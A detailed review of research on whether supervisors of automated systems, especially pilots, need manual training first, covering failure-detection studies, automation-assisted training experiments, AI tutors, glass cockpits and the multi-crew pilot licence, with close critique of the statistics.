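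Pilots detected a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the affected axis. As Gawron reports, they also missed failures only on an axis that they were flying by hand, and never on one that the autopilot was flying. Workload was lowest when they monitored and highest when they flew. (Gawron's review has workload rising with automation, but Ephrath and Curry's own abstract is clear that it fell.)

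This is good evidence that taking the controls doesn't always help people notice failures. But it doesn't count against manual-first training, because all fifteen pilots were professionals with manual experience, including those who detected failures so well on autopilot. There was no group without that experience to compare them with.

The two experiments also used different kinds of failure. In the Illinois experiment, the system began to respond differently to the stick, which a person holding the stick is well placed to notice. According to Wickens and Kessel, the failures in Ephrath's work were deviations introduced into the flight path. A pilot flying by hand through gusts might well correct such a deviation as if it were another gust, without realising that anything had failed. The simulated autopilot did not adapt to the failure, so the deviation would have stayed visible on an axis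 the pilot was only monitoring.

In other comparisons, people controlling a system have done better than people monitoring it. In an experiment by Laurence Young in the 1960s, monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to detect changes in a simpler tracking task. Gawron also describes a study by Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues (1996), in which people did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while looking after a simulated engine. They detected 70% of the engine's malfunctions when they controlled it manually, but less than 40% when automation controlled it and they only monitored.

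That gap is large, but it too concerns controlling the system at the time of the failure rather than having controlled it earlier. It may also have more to do with where people looked than with what they knew. In another of these experiments, people detected fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable, as one would expect if they had learned they could safely look elsewhere. Earlier manual practice might not prevent this, since even an expert can't notice a fault on a display they aren't looking at.

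### Useful cues and spare attention

The engineer William Rouse tried to reconcile these results in 1981. In a passage that Gawron quotes, he suggested that controlling helps when the control task provides cues that directly help to reveal the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, controlling leaves less attention for noticing failures.

This fits the two main experiments fairly well. Following one target with one cursor leaves some attention free, and the stick gives an immediate sign that the response has changed. Landing by hand in fog is demanding, and the controls may give little sign of a slow deviation. Ephrath and Curry had reached a similar view with Young's results in mind. In *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, Micalizzi (1981) summarises their view that monitors detect failures faster when steering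 takes a lot of attention, the controller is slow to adapt to the failure, or the signs of failure are faint compared with the normal variation.

Rouse offered his explanation as a conjecture, after the results were known. Workload alone probably can't explain the difference. Ephrath and Curry separated the effects of workload from those of flying or monitoring, and found that the pilot's role influenced detection most. In the Illinois experiment, the side task hurt controllers more than monitors, as Rouse would expect, but controllers still detected failures better.

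The kind of workload matters as well as the amount. In another experiment by Wickens and Kessel, described by Gawron, mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting failures, while a second tracking task did not. For controllers, the second tracking task did more harm than the arithmetic. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, take this as a sign that automation may shift workload from making responses to perceiving and thinking, rather than reduce it. A supervisor who isn't operating the controls can therefore still be too mentally busy to notice a fault, particularly if the employer has filled the spare time with paperwork or phone calls.

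### A more recent test with airline pilots

In 2019, Gawron still described the research comparing failure detection under manual and automatic control as sparse and contradictory. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty professional pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft both by hand and on autopilot. They believed they were there to judge how realistic the simulation was, so they had less reason to expect failures than the participants in the Illinois experiment, although they had practised calling out failures and been told to report anything odd.

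One problem was an engine that gradually lost power. Pilots took about as long to notice it when flying by hand (20.8 seconds on average) as on autopilot (20.4 seconds), but they noticed it in different ways. When flying by hand, 13 of the 20 first noticed the aircraft's movement and the need to correct it. On autopilot, 13 first noticed a falling engine gauge, perhaps because they had more time to look at the gauges.

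The other problem was ice, which slowly pitched the aircraft's nose up and produced no obvious sign on the displays. Pilots noticed it after 69.8 seconds when flying by hand and 77.7 seconds when using autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .058). Eight pilots using autopilot noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think those two had been correcting for the ice without being aware of it, the danger Wickens and Kessel described in 1977.

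These results fit the part of Rouse's explanation that concerns cues. Flying by hand brought no advantage when a gauge showed the fault, and perhaps a small one when the main sign was in the controls. The results also suggest that detection depends heavily on what signs a failure produces. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course. A caution light reduced misses.

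The Delft experiment can't show whether early manual training helps, because every participant was a qualified pilot. An experiment that could would need some supervisors who had never flown by hand.

The control column in this simulator moved whenever the autopilot made an adjustment, as it does in many aircraft. In the icing scenario, the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column while monitoring noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier, on average, than the seven who didn't. This was the largest difference in the scenario, almost three times as large as the one between manual and automatic flight. However, the pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been the ones who held on.

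If monitors do worse partly because they can't feel what the automation is doing, better equipment might help them more than a manual course. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) asked ten people to work out which of three moving targets an operator was following. Participants were right 88.3% of the time with a hand resting on a joystick that copied the operator's movements, 84.7% when they could only see the joystick move, and 86.6% when it stayed still. Only the difference between feeling and seeing the movements was significant, and the task was to identify a target, not to detect a failure.

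Gilbert and colleagues suspect that people can make sense of these movements because they remember making similar ones. If so, a supervisor who had never used the controls would get less out of feeling them move. But the experiment couldn't test this, because all ten participants had practised as the operator beforehand.

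## What happens when automation does part of the work during training?

In the experiments on failure detection, people either controlled the system or watched it, but trainees in a modern plant or cockpit often work some of the controls while a machine works the rest. To find out how this affects learning, experimenters have trained beginners with partial automation, taken the automation away, and compared them with beginners who trained entirely by hand.

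Such tests don't measure how well learners detect and diagnose failures, because the learners know that the automation is off and nothing has broken. The plant and drone experiments below are therefore evidence about manual skill, and are relevant to supervision only as far as it depends on that skill.

### A simulated juice plant

Clegg, Heggestad and Blalock (2010), in *The Influences of Automation and Trainee Aptitude on Training Effectiveness*, asked novices to run a simulated pasteurising plant. One group controlled it entirely by hand, a second could switch on automation, and a third had automation that switched itself on. According to *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (Blitch, 2012), a master's thesis that Clegg supervised, the plant processed orange juice and the novices learned largely by trial and error. The experimenters measured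 how much good juice the novices produced in a set time and how much they spoiled. In the final phase the automation was no longer available.

Automation helped at the start of training, when the novices knew least. Accounts differ on what happened later. Clegg and colleagues report that automation then hindered performance, whereas Blitch describes an early advantage that shrank until it was no longer significant. In both accounts the manual group caught up, but it is less certain that this group ever did better than the automation group.

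The manual group also improved the most during training, but that proves little because it started lower and had more room to improve. The final phase is a better test because nobody had any help. Losing the automation hurt the performance of people whose automation had switched itself on, but not of those who had switched it on themselves.

It isn't clear why it should matter who starts the automation. People who had to switch it on may sometimes have left it off and so practised more by hand, or deciding when to use it may have made them pay more attention to the plant.

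The effect of automation also depended on the trainees' general intelligence, which predicted training performance less well when automation was present. In an invented example, a strong trainee makes 80 litres an hour by hand and a weak one makes 50, but with automation they make 85 and 78. The automation has helped the weak trainee far more and hidden most of the difference between them. *Research*, Clegg's overview of the laboratory's work, reports that the early help was greatest for lower-ability trainees, but that people who train with automation are often "actually learning less". An instructor who certified trainees on their scores with automation would find it hard to tell which ones could manage alone.

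### Withdrawing the automation gradually

If the trouble comes from losing the automation all at once, withdrawing it gradually should help. Clegg and Heggestad tried this with some learners in a second experiment, which Blitch summarises, by having the automation do less of the work as training went on. They also tried randomly changing which controls the automation handled, so that learners would not always miss the same part of the job.

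Switching subtasks at random between the learner and the machine did not work as a remedy, because performance suffered. Withdrawing the automation gradually did not work either, because learners still did worse once it was gone.

This is more of a problem for automation-only training than for graded training, because Clegg and Heggestad reversed the order of a graded course, starting with automation and adding a little manual practice towards the end. Their result suggests that this late practice may not be enough. It doesn't show what happens when people learn by hand first and get the automation later.

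When performance drops after automation is removed, the learners may have learned less, or they may have needed a few minutes to adjust to the sudden change in the task. Letting people work by hand for a while between the automated practice and the test is one way to tell these explanations apart.

### Landing a simulated drone

Blitch used a design of this kind to find out whether the cost of automation would also appear in a task that depends more on hand control. Twenty undergraduates, all novices, learned to fly a simulated Predator, a large military drone, with a joystick and throttle. Half of them flew by hand throughout. The other half had an autopilot for one of three practice blocks, each consisting of 20 one-minute trials:

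1. In the first block, students slowed the aircraft from 67 to 62 knots while holding its height and heading.
2. In the second, they turned it through 180 degrees while holding its height and speed. For the automation group, the autopilot handled the throttle and pitch (nose up or down). These students controlled only roll, the sideways tilt that makes an aircraft turn.
3. In the third, they descended in a straight line.

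Both groups did the first and third blocks by hand. The four sessions took place on consecutive days where possible, and the experimenters gave no coaching. In the last session everyone attempted five landings. Each involved flying two descending 90-degree turns, lining up with the runway and touching down. The simulator measured how far the aircraft strayed from the ideal path, vertically (glide slope) and sideways (ground track), so lower scores are better.

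| Landing error | Automation group | Manual group | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glide slope, average of five landings | 186 | 124 | Yes |
| Ground track on approach, average | 123 | 103 | No |
| Ground track on final leg, average | 100 | 85 | No |
| Glide slope, first landing | 283 | 195 | No |
| Glide slope, fifth landing | 132 | 111 | No |

Glide slope depends mainly on pitch and throttle, the two controls the autopilot had operated, while ground track depends mostly on roll, which both groups had practised by hand. Blitch thought such a close match would be unlikely unless the autopilot was the cause.

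The automation group seems to have gained nothing in return. Although these students had only one control to think about in the second block, they turned no more accurately than the manual group (their average heading error was 29.5 degrees, against 24.8). They also had no advantage in ground track when landing.

The gap in glide slope shrank from 88 on the first landing to 21 on the fifth, with some 15 to 20 minutes of flying in between. If the autopilot caused the whole gap, a short spell of practice removed most of it. That practice is easy to provide in a simulator, but a supervisor who has to take over a real aircraft gets only one attempt. However, nobody in either group ever landed well enough to meet the simulator's standard, so these figures compare people at a very early stage of learning.

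### How far to trust the drone result

The usual way to express the size of such a gap is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The standard deviations for average glide-slope error were 60 and 65, and each group had ten people:

- typical spread = √((60² + 65²) / 2) ≈ 62.6
- d = (186 − 124) / 62.6 ≈ 1.0

The thesis gives an effect size of 0.91, but its t statistic of 2.24 also implies a value of about 1.0. That is a large effect by the usual conventions, though the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 62-point gap runs from about 3 to 121 points, so the data are compatible with almost no difference and with a very large one.

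The p-value works out at roughly .04, which is weak support because a difference could have appeared on any of three measures. A standard correction for three comparisons would require a value below .017. Blitch was at first surprised that only one measure showed the effect, and worked out the match with the autopilot's controls afterwards. However, all three averages favoured the manual group, and an experiment with 20 people will usually miss a modest difference, so the two non-significant results are poor evidence that ground track was unaffected.

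A worse problem is that the groups may have differed before anyone used the autopilot. Blitch checked for this in the first block and found no significant differences. But the thesis gives the same group averages for the first and third blocks, apart from rounding, so one set must be a copy. In these figures, the automation group met the simulator's standard on an average of 1.3 of its 20 trials and the manual group on 5.7. The figures almost certainly belong to the first block, because they average 3.5, and the thesis separately gives the average for all 20 students as 3.50 in the first block and 6.45 in the third.

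If that is right, the manual group was well ahead from the start:

| Measure | Automation group | Manual group | Manual group's lead (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials passed, first block | 1.3 | 5.7 | 0.96 |
| Airspeed error, first block | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Altitude error, first block | 66 | 48 | 0.56 |
| Glide-slope error, five landings | 186 | 124 | 0.99 |

None of the differences in the first block reached significance, although the number of trials passed came close. With only ten people in each group, these results are weak evidence that the groups started out equal. The manual group's early lead was in controlling height and speed, which a good glide slope also requires. Another explanation for the match that Blitch noticed is therefore that the manual group may have been better with pitch and throttle all along. Adjusting each student's landing scores for their performance in the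 first block would have helped to settle this, but the thesis contains no such analysis.

The copied figures also weaken the claim that automation hid a loss of learning until the final test. That claim depends on the two groups having flown equally well in the third block, but the thesis does not give their real averages for that block. The claim may still be correct, because a separate trial-by-trial analysis of the third block, with its own statistics, found no significant difference between the groups.

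The trial-by-trial analysis of the landings has a different fault. Blitch used it to argue that the automation group was consistently worse and that there was no firm evidence of the groups converging. A comparison between two groups has one degree of freedom, but the thesis reports two, the number for three groups. The effect sizes reported with the analysis also imply 24 participants instead of 20. Perhaps the analysis included a third group that the thesis doesn't describe. The simple comparison of 186 with 124 doesn't have this fault, but the objection about the first block still applies to it.

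The drone experiment's results are consistent with those of the plant experiments, but on their own they are weak evidence that training with an autopilot does any harm. Blitch suggested that automation might degrade training even more for drone operators than for plant operators, but the data can't support that.

### Too little effort, or too little practice?

Psychologists call a difficulty desirable if it makes practice harder, and often less successful at the time, but improves what people remember or can do later. For example, testing yourself on a text usually helps you remember it better than rereading it does. Blitch traces the idea back to 1956, when a review found that learners often carried over more skill from a hard version of a task to an easy one than the other way round. On this view, automation makes practice too easy. The learner sees the plant or aircraft behave properly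 without having to work out how to make it do so, and ends up with a poor mental model of it.

Blitch also proposed a narrower explanation. Only the second block required students to coordinate pitch, throttle and roll. The automation group missed this practice and had to combine all three for the first time when landing. In effect, the autopilot had turned the course into part-task training, in which people practise parts of a task separately before the whole (a method with a mixed record). This would explain why the groups could do equally well in the third block, which involved no turns, and why the automation group caught up somewhat after a few landings. An even simpler explanation is that the automation group had less practice with pitch and throttle, at 40 minutes compared with the manual group's 60.

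The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the learners didn't have to make enough effort, an instructor could make them work harder with the automation still running, perhaps by asking them to predict what it will do next. If they didn't get enough practice at coordination, they need some time operating all the controls themselves, which thinking harder can't replace.

The second plant experiment provides mixed evidence for the coordination account. Switching controls at random gives people practice with different parts of the job but not necessarily with the whole, so its failure fits the account. The result of gradual withdrawal is harder to explain, because learners should have had more to coordinate as training went on. Perhaps they had too little time under mostly manual control.

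The following year, Blitch co-wrote an article that gave less support to the part-task explanation. In *Part-task training in the context of automation*, Gutzwiller, Clegg and Blitch (2013) accepted that automation is one way to divide a task for learners. But they also used an experiment to show that training with automation and part-task training are separable issues, and concluded that the field needed a new way to think about automation in training. If they are right, missed coordination is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

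Experiments with AI tutors give the effort account some support. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week programme for more than 200 chess students. All of them received AI tips at key moments, and some could also ask for help whenever they liked. Those who could ask for help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. Asking for help was harmful when a problem was hard but within the student's reach, and made little difference when it was trivial or far too difficult. This pattern roughly fits the idea of desirable difficulties. However, the students who could ask for help also completed 24% fewer training games, so part of the loss may again come from less practice.

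In the juice plant, learners who switched the automation on themselves avoided the later loss, but in chess, learners who could call for help did worse. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the switch in the plant let people work without automation, while the button in the chess programme added to the help everybody already received. The chess students' requests rose from about five a game in the first week to eleven in the last, even though they knew they were relying on the help too much. Letting learners choose may protect them only if they choose to do more of the work.

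Writing provides a counterexample to the effort account. *Coach not crutch* is the title of a 2025 paper in which *Coach not crutch* (2025) reports that people who practised writing with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised without one, yet improved more on a test a day later. They also improved more than people who received feedback from experienced human editors. Less effort, then, doesn't always mean less learning. One possible reason is that a writing tool leaves behind a piece of text that the learner can study and imitate. An autopilot that holds an aircraft's height gives a novice much less to copy, and the drone students had instructions to ignore their height and speed scores while it was on. (Programming and medicine raise the further question of whether learners can check what such a tool produces.)

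Motivation may matter too. The drone simulator's autopilot flew imperfectly, so trainees in the automation group could not pass any trial in the second block, however well they turned, and this could have discouraged them. The experimenters looked for signs of flagging interest and recorded none, but they did not measure motivation directly.

### Aids that leave the decision to the learner

Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024) measured motivation in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*. They trained 102 people on a quality-control task with an AI system and varied how much of the decision the AI made. In this kind of work, an AI might point out a suspicious mark and leave the decision to the trainee, or reject the part itself.

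When the AI made the whole decision, trainees felt less autonomy, were less motivated and engaged, and acquired less skill. Trainees whose AI made only part of the decision adapted better when the AI failed. Motivation and skill were both lower when the AI made the whole decision, so the result doesn't show that one caused the other.

Coping with an AI that fails is closer to a supervisor's job than running a plant with the automation switched off. But unlike a pilot, who has to keep flying, an inspector can usually put a doubtful part aside. The result favours leaving some of the decision to the learner while the AI is there. It doesn't directly support starting by hand, because the trainees who coped better had practised with AI too. Passalacqua and colleagues acknowledge that companies may struggle to find the resources to redesign their training and update it as the technology changes.

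The experiments in *Fault management in supervisory control* (Kerstholt and Passenier, 2000) are the closest to real supervision. Students from maritime courses supervised several subsystems and had to diagnose disturbances in them. In the first experiment, with 39 students, some disturbances were false alarms, which made the students slower to solve problems. The students also tended to deal with disturbances one at a time, which worked badly when one fault led to others.

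In the second experiment, 30 students had one of two versions of a diagnostic aid. The interactive version asked students to enter symptom values before it gave advice, while the fully automatic version went straight to the correct action. Both gave the same advice, yet students with the automatic version took more wrong actions. Perhaps looking up and entering the symptoms gave the interactive group a better understanding of the situation, and so a better reason to follow the advice.

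When the experimenters took the aids away, the two groups performed equally well, although students who had used the interactive aid followed a more structured approach to solving problems. Gawron mentions this difference in the review of failure detection but leaves out the equal performance, which makes the interactive aid look more beneficial than it was. A structured approach might help with harder faults, or after months without practice, but this test showed no sign of an advantage. Since everyone in the second experiment had trained with one of the two aids, equal performance could mean that neither aid had held the students back, or that both had done so equally.

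## Can student pilots begin on highly automated aircraft?

Small training aircraft now often have autopilots and navigation computers that work much like an airliner's, so a flight school can introduce automation in the first few lessons instead of leaving it to the airline that later hires the student. Several studies have followed pilots who used automation early in their training, but many of these studies deal partly or wholly with a different change, replacing round dials with computer screens.

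### Screens and automation

Pilots call a cockpit "glass" when screens have replaced the traditional dials. The screens show speed, height and heading but don't control them. An autopilot does that, and a flight management system stores the route and can direct the autopilot along it.

Electronic displays and advanced automation don't always come together. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) describes Boeing 737-300s at Continental Airlines that had round dials and a modern flight management system. The aviation news outlet AIN reports in *Not Teaching Autopilot Should Be a Crime* that most training aircraft now have sophisticated screens, but that a large US flight academy forbids its students to use the autopilot. A student can therefore learn on electronic displays and still do all the flying by hand.

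Researchers often treat cockpit screens and automation together. Roessingh, van Gent and colleagues (1998), in *European Collaboration On Transition Training Research for Improved Safety*, counted a cockpit as fully glass only if it also had a flight management system and could diagnose its own faults. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006), in *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight Skills*, used a similar definition, so any loss of skill they found among experienced pilots could come from the screens, the automation or both. How well a student handles an unfamiliar display shows little about whether automation has harmed their flying or whether they can supervise an autopilot.

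### Learning automation in a small aircraft

Casner (2003), in *Learning About Cockpit Automation*, tested whether pilots could learn about automation in a light aircraft and apply what they learned in a jet. Sixteen pilots from local professional flight schools took part. Eight, chosen at random, took a five-flight course in a piston-engined aircraft with a satellite navigation computer, an autopilot and a flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer. They read a textbook chapter before each flight and worked through a list of tasks in the air. The other eight had no course before the test.

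All sixteen then used a computer simulation of a jet's automation, with no training on it and no manual. They had to enter a route from San Francisco to Los Angeles, add and delete waypoints, set up a holding pattern and plan a descent. A pilot who needed any help from the experimenter scored zero for that task. Trained pilots completed 77% of the tasks and untrained pilots 54% (p < .001).

Labels on the equipment showed pilots how to do some of the tasks, which helps explain why the untrained pilots' score seems high for people who had never used it. For example, a pilot asked to find the index page could press the button marked INDEX. Untrained pilots did well on tasks with a label to follow and poorly on the rest, while trained pilots did about equally well on both. Casner concluded that the course had taught principles, which is plausible because the jet's knobs and procedures were quite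 different from those in the small aircraft.

Training helped a lot when pilots had to leave the planned route and rejoin it on a given course. Trained pilots scored 75% and untrained pilots 25%. One trained pilot struggled for about thirty seconds, then asked aloud two questions from the textbook ("Where am I going?" and "How am I going to get there?") and quickly worked out the steps. Pilots did less well on other procedures. They had little success with those that the small aircraft didn't have, and roughly half had trouble setting up a constant-rate descent, although they had practised an almost identical procedure in the air.

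This is good evidence that students can usefully learn automation early, in cheap aircraft. It doesn't show that they can skip manual flying, because all the participants were already qualified commercial pilots who could fly on instruments. They had 300 to 1,600 flight hours, with an average of 1,106.

Casner also argued that manual experience is no substitute for training with automation, partly because total flight hours had little connection with scores. The correlation was −0.36 in the trained group and 0.15 in the other. With only eight pilots in each group, these figures are too imprecise to be of much use. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.85 to 0.46. Every pilot also had at least 300 hours, so the correlations can't show how a pilot with 20 hours would have done. The low scores on unlabelled tasks support the argument better, since hundreds of flight hours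 had not taught the untrained pilots how to operate the jet's computer.

The jet test covered routine use of the automation, and the experimenter froze the simulation while giving help. The test didn't measure whether early training helps a pilot notice a fault or take over from the autopilot.

A companion study, *Teaching Cockpit Automation in the Classroom* (Casner, 2003), also left out the practice flights. Eight flight instructors who taught in piston aircraft attended 18 hours of classes, with a textbook and an overhead projector but no equipment to practise on. After one practice leg in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, they flew a second leg as a test and got 82% of the tasks and questions right without help. On the questions about what the aircraft would do if the crew did nothing more, which are a fair test of a mental model, they got 81% right.

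The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, and the 54% in the other experiment shows how well pilots can do without a course. The result hardly contradicts Bainbridge's doubts about classroom theory, because the instructors had a practice leg and took the test after finishing the course rather than a year later.

### Beginners in glass cockpits

Middle Tennessee State University went further by starting beginners in aircraft with screens, satellite navigation and an integrated autopilot. Students took a single course for both a private pilot's licence and an instrument rating, which allows a pilot to fly in cloud. The new syllabus, developed under a Federal Aviation Administration programme, taught flying through realistic trips and decisions instead of repeated drills.

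In *Best Evidence for the FAA Industry Training Standards (FITS) Program*, Dornan, Craig and colleagues compared how many lessons the new students had to repeat with the records of earlier students who had followed a traditional syllabus in aircraft with round dials. The new students repeated more lessons before their first solo flight but fewer later, and about ten fewer overall. One of them earned both qualifications after only 54.5 hours in the air.

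Since both the aircraft and the syllabus had changed, either could have been responsible. The researchers therefore taught a third group with the traditional syllabus in glass-cockpit aircraft:

| Students | Aircraft | Syllabus | Repeated lessons in instrument training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (1999–2004) | Round dials | Traditional | More |
| 16 (2004) | Glass | Scenario-based | Significantly fewer than both other groups |
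| 11 (2005) | Glass | Traditional | More |

Students on the traditional syllabus also took about as long over the seven slowest lessons in glass-cockpit aircraft as in those with round dials. Dornan and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from the syllabus rather than the technology.

The evidence that the aircraft made little difference is fairly good, though with groups of 11 and 19 a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The evidence that the syllabus made a difference is weaker, because the groups trained in different years, students weren't randomly assigned, and a repeated lesson may not mean the same thing in each syllabus. The published statistics are also puzzling, because the comparison of all 46 students has the degrees of freedom for 34.

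Dornan and colleagues also asked the two glass-cockpit groups about the worst weather in which they would choose to fly on instruments. On average, students from the scenario course wanted at least 3.6 miles of visibility and cloud no lower than 2,200 feet, while those from the traditional course would accept 1.1 miles and 700 feet. The researchers hoped that practice in judging risk had made the scenario students more careful, but didn't yet know whether this caution would last or make them safer. The scenario students also had less flying experience, which might also explain their caution.

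The project shows that beginners can qualify in highly automated aircraft. The scenario course still taught students to control the aircraft by hand, so the project didn't test automation-only training. The extra repeated lessons before the first solo flight may suggest that the equipment interferes with learning to fly by looking outside. McCracken, Fanjoy and Dillman (2011), in *Flight Training Success in Technologically Advanced Aircraft (TAA)*, report that the Tennessee researchers had noticed glass-cockpit students paying less attention to visual procedures.

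### Moving between screens and dials

Someone who has learned only on screens may later have to fly an older aircraft with round dials. *Digital Training to Analog Flying* (Whitehurst and Rantz, 2011) reports on students at one college who switched from screens to dials during their training. After the switch, 95% had trouble keeping track of the flight. The trouble was slight for 34%, moderate for 33% and significant for 21%, and another 7% were still struggling at the end of that phase of the course. The 5% who had no trouble had all used dials before.

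In *Transitioning from Digital to Analog Instrumentation*, Whitehurst and Rantz (2011) tried to reproduce the problem on a desktop simulator. Six students practised in a simulated Cessna 182 with screens. Three then switched to a version with dials, and three kept the screens. Those who switched flew less accurately in cruise (p = .04) and on the approach to land (p = .002).

However, the p-values are misleading. The analysis treated its 24 data points as independent, but they were evidently four flights by each of the six students. Flights by the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is much weaker than it would be from 24 people. Whitehurst and Rantz presented the experiment as a preliminary study and called for a larger one.

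In another simulator experiment, people learned the basics of flying and then searched for a crashed aircraft and its survivors. Whether they had learned with dials or screens made no significant difference to how well they flew the search. Overall, people flew worse with screens than with dials, although they preferred the screens.

Moving from dials to screens can also cause difficulty. McCracken and colleagues followed 35 students at Purdue University whose training fleet switched to screens between two flight tests. Eighteen of them scored lower on the second test, by an average of 0.29 points out of 5. The researchers had expected scores to rise with experience and thought the new aircraft had probably contributed. But the two courses differed slightly, the instructors were also new to the aircraft, and no group kept the old aircraft, so it's impossible to know how many students would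 have done worse anyway.

Surveys of working pilots don't answer the question. Di Renzo and Bliss, in *The Impact of Transition Training on Adapting to Technically Advanced Aircraft*, surveyed 48 pilots training at a US regional airline in 2008. Pilots who had first learned on dials alone gave similar answers about adapting to advanced cockpits to those who had learned on both dials and screens. Only one had learned on screens alone, so the survey couldn't show how pilots who start that way adapt. Two thirds of the trainees thought that a combination of dials and screens made the change easier.

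The studies suggest that a sudden change of display causes problems, at least for a while, but they don't show that people trained on glass cockpits lack manual skill. The students in Whitehurst and Rantz's experiment flew the simulator themselves throughout, but had to look in different places for information after the change. A few lessons with dials may be worthwhile for anyone likely to fly an older aircraft, but that is much less training than a long manual apprenticeship.

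### The multi-crew pilot licence

Airline pilots traditionally train on small single-propeller aircraft, move to larger ones with several engines, and finally learn to fly an airliner as part of a crew. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, introduced the multi-crew pilot licence (MPL). The MPL allows schools to train people directly as airline co-pilots but is not meant to replace the older commercial licence, according to *AC FCL-9(1)* (2020), a circular from Singapore's aviation authority, CAAS.

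Multi-crew pilot licence (MPL) courses replace some flying in real aircraft with simulator time, but they still include manual flying. The UK CAA's *Multi pilot licence for aeroplanes* lists both visual and instrument flying in the course, which requires no previous qualifications. Etihad Airways' course includes a block of 56.5 hours in real aircraft, three of them spent learning to prevent or recover from loss of control. Later blocks of 44, 150 and 48 hours take place in simulators and other training devices. Cadets can also fly by hand in a simulator, so they may spend fewer hours in the air without getting less manual practice.

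The MPL is therefore closer to graded training than to automation-only training. Comparing its graduates with other pilots can help show how much early experience in real aircraft an airline pilot needs, but not what would happen if pilots had none.

*A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL* (Balkan, Soran and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers 123 first officers with an MPL and 251 with conventional training, all in one airline's fleet. The researchers used records of ordinary flights between January 2024 and March 2025 to count how often flights exceeded set limits for 17 kinds of event. The MPL group had significantly fewer hard landings (p = .008) and touchdowns too far along the runway (p < .001). It also did better on stall warnings and fuel imbalance.

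This is decent evidence against the fear that MPL graduates land badly, but weaker evidence that MPL training produces better pilots. The airline didn't assign people to the two kinds of training at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or experience from the start. MPL cadets may also have had more practice with the airline's procedures, since schools train them for a particular airline.

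The statistics are another reason for caution. After a standard correction for 17 comparisons, which requires p < .003, the result for long touchdowns remains significant but the one for hard landings does not. Balkan and colleagues also used a test that assumes independent observations, but the same pilots flew many times, so a few who habitually land long could have a large effect on the totals.

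Records of ordinary flights contain few serious failures. Todd and Thomas (2013), in *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, looked at abnormal situations as well, using simulator tests from three Australian airlines along with checks on normal flights. They compared pilots who had built up experience elsewhere with cadets, whom airlines recruit with little or no flying experience. (Cadets don't necessarily hold an MPL.)

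Every pilot in both groups met the required standard. The groups differed in how many pilots exceeded it, but most of these differences were not consistent across airlines. However, cadets and other pilots with few hours did less well on leadership and situation awareness at all three airlines. Situation awareness is roughly the up-to-date picture that a supervisor lacks when out of the loop. At one airline, the gap was smaller among cadets after five years. Todd and Thomas considered the cadet route a valid option and suggested giving new pilots more practice in leadership and situation awareness.

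Earlier assessments were also favourable, though less rigorous. Wikander and Dahlström, in *The Multi Crew Pilot Licence*, reviewed the first seven years of the scheme and found no sign of significant shortcomings compared with traditional training. They relied on published material, conferences and interviews. They also doubted that any school had yet based its course on competence instead of hours. In 2014 the Flight Safety Foundation reported that captains at participating airlines typically accepted MPL graduates, and sometimes preferred them. FlightGlobal reported similar early feedback, but also that courses varied considerably between countries. A good result at one airline may therefore not apply to the licence in general.

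Multi-Crew Pilot Licence (MPL) training expanded in 2025, according to The Baltic Times' *Pilot Training Market 2025* (2026), which draws on a training company's view of the market. The airline easyJet and its training partner CAE have reopened their MPL programme for five years, with cadets due to start in late 2026 (50skyshades, *CAE and easyJet extend Multi-Crew Pilot Licence cadet training partnership*).

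In 2025 India's aviation regulator had a committee studying whether to adopt the MPL. Aviation Today reported resistance from Indian pilots, one of whom pointed out that two large pilots' associations had long opposed the licence because of reduced manual skill and heavy reliance on automation. The same pilot warned that many Indian flying schools might have to close, which may be a legitimate concern for the schools but has no bearing on how well MPL graduates fly.

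### What pilots want to learn

When Continental Airlines bought its first Boeing 757s in the 1990s, Wiener and colleagues followed 150 volunteers who were learning to fly them. Most had never flown an aircraft with a glass cockpit, and the 757 also had a full flight management system. The volunteers answered questionnaires on the first day of training, three or four months after it, and after about a year of flying the aircraft.

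Morale was high, and the pilots were generally positive about the automation and their training. They also worried about losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look outside. These pilots were experienced and already had basic flying skills, so their answers can't show whether a beginner would acquire them. Only 99 of the 147 pilots with usable first questionnaires completed all three stages, and the less enthusiastic pilots may have been more likely to drop out.

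One incident in the report suggests why pilots might want more training in both flying and automation. It came from a national database and probably didn't involve Continental. During supervised airline flying, a new pilot and an instructor were both looking down at the flight computer, trying to program a descent. The pilot had accidentally selected 10,000 feet, and the aircraft descended through its assigned altitude of 24,000 feet before they levelled off at 21,000. The pilot thought computers required hands-on experience, but that the priority was still to "fly the airplane first!"

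European pilots surveyed by Roessingh and colleagues ranked knowledge of automation first among seven groups of skills in which they needed extra training, and manual flying fourth. But these were working pilots, who presumably had much more manual flying experience than students do. Their ranking is a reason to improve airline courses, and perhaps to start teaching automation sooner, but not to cut beginners' manual flying lessons.

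AIN's March 2025 opinion piece argues for teaching the autopilot sooner. The writer had heard from a pilot who had graduated from the academy that forbids autopilots and was struggling in training at a regional airline. The writer thinks students need to use an autopilot until it becomes a natural part of flying, and quotes the pilot and safety expert Steve Green to explain why: "You can't monitor it if you don't understand it."

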